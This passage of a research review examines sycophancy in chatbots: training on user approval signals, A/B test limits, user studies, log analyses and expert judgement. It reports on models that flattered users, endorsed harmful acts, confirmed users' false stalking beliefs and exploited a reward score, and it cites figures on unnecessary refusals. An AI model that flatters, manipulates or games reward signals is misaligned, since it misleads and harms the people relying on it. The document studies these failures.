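The live experiment supports part of what the simulations found. Even a modest weight on user reactions changed the model's behaviour in ways that users rewarded but that did not improve its scores on other measures. The experiment did not reproduce the extreme harms, perhaps because the training also used other rewards. But Han and colleagues broke down their results by type of conversation, not by how vulnerable the users were, so they would probably have missed the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues describe.

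### Predicting hearts before release

The reward model for hearts could also be used to predict live results. Han and colleagues took ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly for hearts, and calculated each one's average predicted score on the same 10,000 prompts. They compared these scores with the changes in heart rate found in A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95, meaning that the predicted scores accounted for about 90% of the variation in the live results. With only ten versions, a standard approximation puts the true correlation between about 0.80 and 0.99, which is strong even at the low end.

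Han and colleagues propose using the score to decide which versions to release. A developer could hold back a version likely to receive fewer hearts without first exposing users to it. They recommend using the score only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety, because it mainly captures positive tone.

That condition is essential because the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so a high score is weak evidence of accuracy. A rule that updates must not lose hearts could also block an improvement, because a version that flattered people less might well receive fewer hearts even if experts judged it safer.

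The correlation may also weaken once a developer trains on the score. The ten versions had not learned to exploit the score, but the aggressive version later did. The score still correctly predicted that this version would receive more hearts, but it did not show that some of them would come from needless farewells.

### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

A March 2026 paper by Nie and colleagues is the longest published record of this kind of training, covering 15 versions of Meta's social chatbots. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth (how regularly people used the product) and 19.4% in depth (how much they used it).

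The team was more cautious with user signals than Han and colleagues. It trained models to predict hearts, thumbs-ups, thumbs-downs, written feedback, and whether the user would reply within ten minutes. It used only the predictions of thumbs-ups and replies, and only to help choose good answers for the chatbot to imitate. Nie and colleagues call the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

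After the twelfth version had an unusually high predicted win rate but did badly with real users, the team set a limit on predicted win rates. It now aims for a reward-model win rate of about 60% against the previous version and treats anything above 65% as a sign of over-optimisation. The team also compares results on conversations from user traffic with results on internal conversations. The twelfth version's win rate was high on user traffic but only 43.7% on the internal conversations. The next three versions stayed within the limit and increased engagement again, although three successes are little evidence for the exact threshold.

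Han and colleagues propose treating a low predicted score as a reason to stop. Meta's social chatbot team also treats a very high score as a reason for suspicion.

The chatbots improved in some ways that users would probably endorse on reflection. Between the second and eighth versions, the share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Unnecessary refusals in user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5% over the course of the project. But the share of answers with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and none of the main response measures that Nie and colleagues list tests for sycophancy. The engagement gains could therefore have come from better conversation, more flattery or both.

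### What an A/B test can miss

Even a well-run A/B test may not detect a rare harm. Suppose the current model encourages someone to do something dangerous in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and a new version raises this to 1.5. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 5,000 more harmful conversations each day.

A standard formula gives the number of conversations needed for each version:

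n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The two harm rates are p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.00015. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a test of two equally harmful versions would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. The value 0.84 sets the test's power, the chance of detecting the increase if it is real, at 80%. The test needs about 784,000 conversations per version, and more if many come from the same people.

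By the same formula, detecting a rise in next-day returns from 50% to 51% takes only about 39,000 people per version. A test large enough to show that users come back more often can therefore be far too small to show that the new version harms more of them. Even a million prompts, the minimum for each version in Meta's heart experiment, might not be enough, because they would make up only 500,000 conversations if conversations averaged two prompts.

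The largest developers can easily collect 784,000 conversations, but a person or an automated system has to identify the harmful ones. User ratings can't be relied on for this, because a user who enjoys being encouraged may click thumbs-up on a harmful conversation, and the test will then count it as a success.

An automated classifier could help, but harm is so rare that false alarms can outnumber the harmful conversations it catches. Suppose it catches 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. It will flag about 10.8 conversations per 10,000 with the old version and 11.2 with the new one. Detecting that difference would take nearly 11 million conversations per version.

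If experts read the flagged conversations and removed the false alarms, the number would fall to about 980,000 per version. They would have to read about 2,200 conversations in all, which a large company could manage. But this works only if the experts can recognise the harm from a single conversation. They could probably do so when a model praises a plan to steal medication, but not when it slowly strengthens a delusion over several weeks.

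## What studies of users show about approval and harm

Experiments with simulated users can show what a model might learn from approval, but not how flattery affects people. Some researchers study those effects by randomly assigning people to more or less flattering chatbots and questioning them afterwards. Others search large numbers of real conversations for signs of harm, which gives more evidence about ordinary use but much less about causes.

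### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. Reddit users had decided that the person asking was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Participants read either an answer endorsing the person's behaviour or one that agreed with the Reddit users. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

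The table shows how much the flattering answers changed people's ratings, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Rating | Imagined dispute, with tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, with source varied (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
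| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the first and third experiments, the flattering answers also raised trust in the model by 6% to 9%. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read flattering answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

These results matter for release decisions because the same randomly assigned change raised approval and made people less willing to make amends. A developer who compared the two chatbots in an A/B test would have seen results similar to the last two rows of the table and preferred the flattering chatbot.

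Whether the change was harmful depends on who was at fault. Reddit's verdict is a rough guide to that in the imagined disputes. In the real conflicts, nobody had heard the other side, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Cheng and colleagues measured participants' intentions right after the conversation, and these may differ from what they did later.

A warm, humanlike style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the answer. Participants trusted the supposed person more than the AI, but the answer did not influence them more when they thought a person had written it.

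Participants rated the flattering and critical chatbots as equally objective, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), which suggests that many did not notice the bias. One reason may be that the models rarely told users outright that they were right. One user asked whether it had been wrong to deceive a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. A model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. A developer who responds to complaints about flattery by toning down the praise could therefore leave in place the more harmful part, which is the indirect approval of what users did.

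### How much agreement is too much

Cheng and colleagues also compared 11 models with human advisers. On general advice questions, the human advisers endorsed what the user had done or planned 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48 percentage points higher. The models sided with 51% of Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as lying about having sent documents or forging a supervisor's signature.

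The 47% figure leaves out answers that neither endorsed nor rejected the act. The typical model took a side on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of all the statements, which is still a lot for acts such as forging signatures.

Which people a chatbot should resemble is also debatable. Simanaitis Says (2026), a blog, quotes a July 2026 letter to Science in which Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned how to interpret the findings. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accepted that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. They had compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the dispute, and got similar results with paid online workers. The reply leaves open whether friends would be more supportive or franker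 than strangers.

The experiments with people had a related weakness. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism, so they could not tell whether flattery made people less willing to apologise or criticism made them more willing. They had considered using neutral answers but found that people often read them as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, made a neutral chatbot by having a second model remove validating language from its answers. They compared it with a sycophantic chatbot in a study of 1,099 people, using a single conversation about a conflict. The sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's point of view less. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but these results suggest that part of the effect they found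 came from criticism that made people reconsider. If so, a chatbot that merely stopped flattering people would leave them less willing to apologise than one that challenged them.

### Three weeks of advice

A single conversation can't show whether people tire of flattery or whether its effects build up. Ibrahim and colleagues studied this in a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. They assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Each chatbot user had 12 conversations about personal decisions, many of them unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. All three chatbots ran on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o and differed mainly in their instructions.

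People found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the others, felt better after talking to it and were more inclined to act on its advice. They also felt increasingly understood by it over the weeks. After the April 2025 rollback, Kelsey Piper suggested that people come to hate flattery when it is everywhere. That did not happen within three weeks in this study, though participants were paid to keep talking and the chatbot's flattery may have been subtler than HH's.

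People with the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. They were also nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. In another of the studies, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot led people to expect that a friend, relative or partner would take more effort to understand them.

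These effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The sycophantic chatbot did not significantly change how much time people spent with others, how well they felt other people understood them, or how ready they were to admit they might be wrong. Its effect on their general mood did not differ from that of the other chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to measure social satisfaction only as an exploratory outcome, so that result especially needs repeating.

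In a separate test, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and picked one to keep talking to. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with about 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging chatbot more often called it the most objective. A developer who asks only which version people prefer will not learn these reasons.

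### Heavy use and loneliness

Researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They varied whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether their conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

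The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever condition they were in. Fang and colleagues also found that people who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more drawn to it socially, tended to be more dependent on it.

The first result doesn't rule out modest effects. A trial with n people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about

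2.8 × √(2/n)

standard deviations, where 2.8 is the sum of the 1.96 and 0.84 used in the earlier calculation for A/B tests. With about 327 people using each kind of text or voice, that is 0.22 standard deviations. Taking people's starting levels into account makes a trial more sensitive, but the researchers could still have missed effects as small as some of those that Ibrahim and colleagues found. All the groups used a chatbot, so the trial also couldn't show whether people would have been better off without one.

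The link between heavy use and loneliness is only a correlation. A chatbot might make people lonelier by taking up their evenings, but people who are already lonely or having a bad month may also use it more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship with chatbots on Character.AI predicted lower well-being about a year later, but the same uncertainty applies. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and the researchers' statistical correction for the missing people can't replace their answers.

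A better way to measure the effects of AI assistants is to have people stop using them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used software to block more than thirty assistants. Participants had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and 84.4% used it mostly for productivity.

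Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group. For someone of average loneliness, this is like moving from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Participants also met more people in person and felt better supported. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to a chatbot. Mood, broader psychological well-being and time spent working did not change significantly.

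The trial measured the effect of using AI at all, so it provides little evidence about flattery. Participants also knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI may have expected to feel better as a result. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the trial, but 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day group answered the follow-up survey, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

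Still, the finding is evidence against treating regular use as proof of benefit. An engagement metric would have counted these people as satisfied, and they may well have been, since a chatbot can save someone an hour's work and also remove the reason to phone a colleague. But the reduction in loneliness was no larger for people who had spent more time per day on AI, so the trial doesn't support using daily minutes as a measure of harm either.

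Other trials have found no harm, or some benefit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. It found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships, though a sample that small would miss most modest effects. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) found that students' loneliness fell faster if they had access to Flourish, an app designed to improve well-being. A chatbot's effect therefore probably depends on what its makers designed it to do and what people would have done instead.

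### Conversations that could mislead people

Company logs include people in much worse situations than those in trials, who have usually agreed to take part and whom researchers try not to harm. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Mrinank Sharma led both this work and the 2023 study of sycophancy in five assistants.

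They looked for three ways in which a conversation could lead people away from the truth or from their own values:

- The chatbot could distort beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against the user.
- It could distort value judgements, if the user relies on it to decide who is a good person or what is right.
- It could distort actions, if the user lets it make personal decisions or write personal messages.

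To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude models read and classify the conversations. A smaller model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, and a larger one rated the severity of problems in the rest, from none to severe. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, found in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The other two problems were rarer. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis.

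The risk varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% of those on health and below 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. A developer that averages over all conversations will therefore underestimate the risk in personal ones, much as an average hid Claude's routing bug in 2025.

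Sycophantic validation was the usual cause when a conversation had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. The user, rather than Claude, usually proposed the false story. Claude then confirmed it, and the user built on the answer. In some severe cases, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of organised stalking, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

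Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of actual harm as well as potential harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. In 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

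These figures probably miss many cases, since people rarely return to a chatbot to explain how its advice turned out. Classifier errors could make the figures too high or too low. The researchers report that over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human rating, but on a four-level scale, a moderate case rated as severe would still meet that standard. If the model wrongly rated 4 in every 10,000 conversations as severe, those errors would make up about half of the severe cases for distorted beliefs.

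### How people rated those conversations

Sharma and colleagues then examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-ups than the overall baseline. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it didn't arise just because users rate conversations about some subjects more highly than others.

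Among conversations with signs of actual harm, the share of thumbs-ups was again above the baseline when users had apparently adopted false beliefs. It was well below the baseline when they had acted against their values or accepted value judgements that weren't their own. Users in the last two groups often expressed regret, whereas most people who had adopted a false belief still held it. Developers can therefore use thumbs ratings to detect harm that users recognise, but relying on them may reward harm that goes unnoticed.

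The comparison has two weaknesses. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer, and the people who rate a conversation are not a random sample. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied with both flagged and ordinary conversations, but satisfied users in flagged conversations are twice as likely to click as anyone else. The thumbs-up rate for flagged conversations would then be

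(0.7 × 2) / (0.7 × 2 + 0.3) ≈ 82%,

compared with 70% for ordinary ones, although satisfaction is the same. This is a serious problem for someone trying to measure satisfaction. It matters less for predicting what a model will learn, because a developer that trains on thumbs ratings has only the clicks it receives, whatever led people to click.

Such clicks need not determine the outcome. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts to elicit one of the three distortions from Claude, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the answers that the reward model scored highest. This did not change the rate of harmful answers much.

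### How common the warning signs are

For a later study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. It used an automated classifier to check these for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position under pressure and gave praise in proportion to merit. The classifier flagged sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

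Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones. People also pushed back on Claude more often in conversations about relationships, in 21% of them compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. Across all subjects, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% where the user didn't. Pushback may have caused some of this difference, but people may also push back more in the kinds of conversation where Claude already tends to give way.

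The 9% figure can't be compared directly with the much higher rates that Cheng and colleagues reported. They measured how often models endorsed an action, counting only answers that took a side, and often used posts chosen because the user was in the wrong. Anthropic used ordinary conversations, a different definition and newer models. Its classifier was a Claude model, although staff checked a small subset of its decisions by hand.

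In its October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are rare, small differences in measurement could change the numbers considerably.

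These percentages are hard to compare with Anthropic's, because OpenAI counted people over a week and Anthropic counted conversations. They also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some people with psychosis will use any product this popular, so the figure would be above zero even if the chatbot responded perfectly to all of them.

For a release decision, the useful measure would be the change in how often these signs appear when a developer randomly assigns people to a new version. Because the signs are so rare, the test would have to be very large.

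### People who notice flattery, and people who want it

Many users notice sycophancy and dislike it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the ChatGPT forum on Reddit, dating from the second half of 2025. Some users tested ChatGPT by proposing business ideas they knew were weak to see whether it objected. Others asked several chatbots the same question, or asked it twice with a different slant. One user, who wanted ChatGPT to "just answer the damn question directly", complained that every answer opened with praise.

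The users' judgements were not always reliable. One user recalled that the April release of GPT-4o was objective and that only versions after May were too agreeable, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly agreeable version that April.

Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy. This figure is weak evidence of how common the concern is among users in general, because they found the posts by searching for 73 related terms, and people who enjoy a flattering answer have less reason to start a thread about it.

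These users had mostly noticed obvious signs of flattery, such as answers that began with "Perfect" or "Absolutely phenomenal question", or had deliberately set a test. This may explain why they seem to contradict the participants who rated flattering and critical chatbots as equally objective. It is harder to notice that a calm, reasonable-sounding answer has left out the other person's side of a quarrel. Complaints may therefore be a good way to detect a model like HH but a poor way to detect one that flatters more subtly.

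Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticised researchers for neglecting what people perceive. None of the measurement methods they reviewed involved asking people whether an answer seemed sycophantic. They recommended the term "agreeableness bias" for results obtained without measuring human perception. Cheng, Ibrahim and their colleagues have since asked participants how they perceived the chatbots, but both of Anthropic's log studies relied on AI models to judge the conversations.

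The criticism matters most when a developer wants to predict how users will react to a model. It matters less for judging harm, because people can act on bad advice without suspecting flattery. When a classifier's result differs from users' judgement, the classifier may be wrong or the users may have missed something. Finding out which requires some evidence of what happened to the users afterwards.

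Noshin and colleagues describe users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation who sought supportive answers, and argue that removing sycophancy entirely could be a mistake. Many people who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o said much the same. Comfort is a benefit, and a chatbot can acknowledge that someone is hurt without agreeing that everyone else is to blame.

There is little evidence so far on whether flattery helps or harms the loneliest users. In experiments with simulated users, a model learned to single out vulnerable ones. Ibrahim and colleagues, however, found that the main effects of their sycophantic chatbot did not depend on the strength of people's social networks. They chose participants to represent the American population by age, gender and ethnicity, so the sample probably included few people with nobody else to talk to.

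## How far expert warnings can be trusted

Many users don't notice subtle flattery, and some who notice it like it, so a developer can't rely on ratings to expose it. Some expert testers were right to doubt HH, but that is only weak evidence that the next expert warning will be right. Research on expert judgement, much of it done long before chatbots existed, gives some idea of when a developer should believe such a warning.

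### What testers notice and what they miss

An automated test can find only the faults it was built to find, but a person talking to a model may notice one that nobody expected. Han and colleagues spotted Meta AI's needless farewells by reading its answers; the live test had shown only more heart reactions. They warn that reading answers by hand doesn't scale and can miss subtler changes.

Testers also see whole conversations. A thumbs-up applies to one answer, so it can't show that a model has praised all ten of a user's ideas or slowly abandoned a correct position. Testers who know the Model Spec can recognise when an answer breaks one of its rules, which ordinary users have no reason to check.

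But testers can hold only so many conversations. If a fault occurs in a fraction f of conversations, the chance of meeting it at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

A tester who has 50 conversations will almost certainly meet a fault that affects one in ten, but will probably miss a much rarer one. Anthropic's researchers found severe potential to distort beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 of Claude's conversations. At that rate, the same tester has a 4% chance of seeing a case, and ten such testers have a 32% chance between them. Testers can improve these odds by imitating vulnerable users, but they then learn little about how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

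Experience can also dull a tester's judgement. Someone who has spent months with a slightly flattering model may start to find its tone normal. GG's early testers may have missed its flattery for this reason.

Testers' tastes may also differ from the public's. Lambert observes that many people at the leading labs use elaborate prompts or unusual versions of a model, so their experience is unlike the average user's. He adds that people testing an odd model can convince themselves that it is either good or bad.

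### Clinicians and formulas

Psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared experts' predictions about people with those of simple statistical rules. Given the same information, the rules were rarely worse and often much better.

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) traces the evidence back to a study of parole in Illinois in the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners on 21 factors, such as whether they had held a job, and gave one point for each favourable answer. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, only one committed another crime. Of the 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did.

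Burgess then compared his method with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists for a group of 1,000 men.

| Who made the prediction | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |

The formula won only narrowly, but it also made a prediction for every prisoner, whereas the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

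Later reviews found the same pattern. According to Recht's summary, Grove and colleagues examined 136 comparisons of formulas and experts in 2000. The formula was clearly more accurate in 46% of them, the two were about equal in 48%, and the experts were clearly more accurate in less than 6%. A 2006 review of 48 comparisons by Ægisdóttir and colleagues favoured statistical methods in 52% and experts in 10%. Formulas do less well in medical diagnosis, where the few studies so far show they rarely beat doctors' judgement. Much of the difference between formulas and doctors comes from how readily each classifies a patient as ill.

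Recht argues that formulas win almost by definition when the score is an average. Suppose 80% of past releases with similar test results turned out well, so a formula gives each new one a probability p of 0.8. A common way to score such predictions is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the release turns out well and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The formula's average score is

0.8 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.16.

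An expert who trusts some releases more than others might give half of them a 0.95 probability of turning out well and the other half 0.65. If these hunches contain no information, the expert's average score is 0.1825, which is worse than the formula's. If 95% of the first half and 65% of the second turn out well, the score improves to 0.1375. Departing from the formula helps only when the expert knows something relevant that the formula leaves out.

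This research does not show that a developer should trust an A/B test over its testers. Meehl wrote about questions with a few possible outcomes, where the expert and the formula use the same information and there are many similar past cases. Testers read conversations, while OpenAI's A/B test counted clicks and visits, so they used different information. OpenAI also made only five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, too few to show which test results predict a good release.

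An A/B test is not a formula in Meehl's sense either. Burgess compared his points with what prisoners did after their release, but OpenAI's account of its checks does not mention comparing A/B results with how users later fared. Without such a comparison, the company had no more statistical reason to trust the test as a measure of benefit to users than to trust the testers.

### Guessing how users will react

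Better evidence about software comes from Microsoft, where Ronny Kohavi led the team that ran A/B tests for the company's websites. Kohavi, Crook and colleagues (2009) report in *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* that only about a third of the ideas they tested improved the metric they targeted. Another third made no significant difference, and the rest made the metric worse. Teams had thought each of these ideas was good enough to build. The Bing blog (2013) reports an even lower success rate for Microsoft's search engine, which engineers had already optimised.

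Teams may have tested mainly the ideas they were unsure about, which would make their judgement look worse than it was. Kohavi and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that fewer than half of new features succeeded even at Amazon, where it was common practice to test every new feature.

People were also poor at predicting the results of particular tests. A company that had designed a new search box for a property website asked 21 people which of six versions would win. Three chose correctly, about as many as random guessing would produce. In a separate contest, more than 200 people predicted the results of eight A/B tests, each with three possible answers. They averaged 2.3 correct answers, compared with about 2.7 for random guessing, and nobody got more than five right.

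Some confident warnings were wrong too. When the Amazon engineer Greg Linden proposed recommending products based on what was in a customer's shopping basket, a senior marketing executive objected that this would distract people from paying. The company told Linden to stop working on it. He tested the idea anyway, and it was so successful that other websites copied it.

All these people were trying to predict what users would do, which an A/B test measures directly. The Model Behavior team's concern about HH was about how the model treated people, so the testers could have objected to HH even if they expected users to like it. Microsoft's experience is therefore a good reason to doubt testers who predict that users will leave, but not those who say that the model praises bad business plans.

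Kohavi's success rates also depend on the chosen metric, which can mislead. The testing company Optimizely (2018) quotes Kohavi's observation that worse search results make people search more and click on more advertisements, at least until they switch to another search engine. An engineer who warned against such a change would appear wrong as long as the company looked only at searches and revenue.

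Lambert quotes Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's rule that "when the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right", because the company is probably measuring the wrong thing. That explanation fits HH, but Bezos gives no figures to show that the anecdotes are usually right.

### The broken leg

Meehl recognised that an expert may know a decisive fact that a formula omits. In his example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the 90% and predict that he will stay at home.

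Glotz's broken leg is a good reason to override the formula's prediction that he will go to the cinema because it is a specific fact that others can check, its effect on the trip is obvious, and it is too rare for the formula to have taken it into account. A tester's sense that a model is "off" may come from something the metrics omit, but nobody else can check it or tell how it would affect users, so by itself it is a weaker reason to override the metrics.

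A tester can turn such a feeling into evidence by finding out what caused it. If the suspicion is flattery, the developer can compare the old and new versions on the same bad business plans, as OpenAI could have done with GG and HH. Suppose reviewers who don't know which version wrote which answer find that the old one points out the main flaw in 30 of 40 plans and the new one in 18. The rate has then fallen from 75% to 45%. The standard error of the difference is

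√(0.75 × 0.25 / 40 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 40) ≈ 0.10,

or about 10 percentage points, so the fall is nearly three times as large and unlikely to be due to chance. The reviewers have to read only 80 answers. The result doesn't show how often people ask about bad business plans, but it gives the decision-makers a specific fault to weigh against the A/B test.

Some experts may notice real problems without being able to explain them. Meehl proposed checking how often an expert had been right when reporting the same feeling before. Whether an unexplained warning deserves attention depends on how good that record is.

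Few testers can have such a record yet. Suppose a team has objected to five releases and three of them turned out badly. A 95% confidence interval for the team's true success rate runs from about 15% to 95%, so its judgement could be very poor or excellent. With a handful of updates a year, narrowing this range could take many years. Developers could learn faster by giving testers unlabelled pairs of models, one of them trained to flatter users, and recording how often the testers identified it.

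### How closely experts agree

If experts disagree about the same answer, the developer's decision may depend on whom it happens to ask. The clinicians who graded ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI in October 2025 agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, but some of that agreement would have occurred by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

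A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the clinicians approved of half the answers, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they approved of 80%, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be only between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI described the reliability as "fair" but didn't publish the share of answers that the clinicians approved.

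Clinicians who disagree about single answers can still detect a difference between models. Suppose each clinician independently misjudges 15% of answers. Two of them will agree just under 75% of the time, in line with OpenAI's figures. If the share of undesirable answers falls from 40% to 20%, these clinicians will on average report a fall from 43% to 29%, which is smaller than the real improvement but still visible. In OpenAI's study, the clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

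Errors that experts share are harder to detect. OpenAI used written guides to good and bad answers, which outside experts had reviewed, both to train GPT-5 and to measure its progress. Clinicians in its network also wrote ideal answers. The clinicians' grades of GPT-5 may therefore partly reflect how well it had learned to give answers the network liked, much as thumbs-ups become a less useful test once a developer has trained on them. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with an advocacy group, also judged GPT-5 safer, which gives those grades some support.

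*What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, compared clinically trained experts' and lay people's ratings of how far answers soothed the user, reframed the problem or endorsed what the user had said. The table shows agreement between raters as kappa, or as a closely related statistic for pairs of lay raters.

| Quality | Between two experts | Between two lay people | Between the average lay and expert ratings |
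|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

The experts agreed with each other much more than the lay people did, but they agreed least about endorsement, the quality closest to sycophancy. Only 60 answers were rated by both experts, so the estimate of their agreement on endorsement is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

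Large numbers of users can partly make up for their disagreement. If k people rate an answer and the agreement between any two of them is ρ, the reliability of their average is about

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

For endorsement, the average of 50 lay ratings would have a reliability of 0.81, compared with 0.57 for the average of two experts. A second group of 50 people would therefore give similar ratings, but both groups could be wrong. If most people mistake endorsement for understanding, asking more people won't correct the mistake.

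Experts may also value things that users don't notice. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) examined chatbots' advice to people whose abusers use technology against them. Participants rated how confident they would be in following the advice and how difficult that would be. Their ratings differed between chatbots, but not significantly between answers that experts had judged perfect and imperfect. Only 22 answers were perfect, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, someone can feel confident about following bad advice, which could be dangerous in these cases.

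### Whose priorities should count

Han and colleagues argue that experts may be the wrong people to ask. They criticise the reliance on annotators, whose judgements follow a company's guidelines and "may not reflect the priorities of everyday users". They write that the real aim is to give users "utility, delight, and trust", not to satisfy an annotator. Many of GPT-4o's defenders, who said the model had helped them, resented being told it was bad for them.

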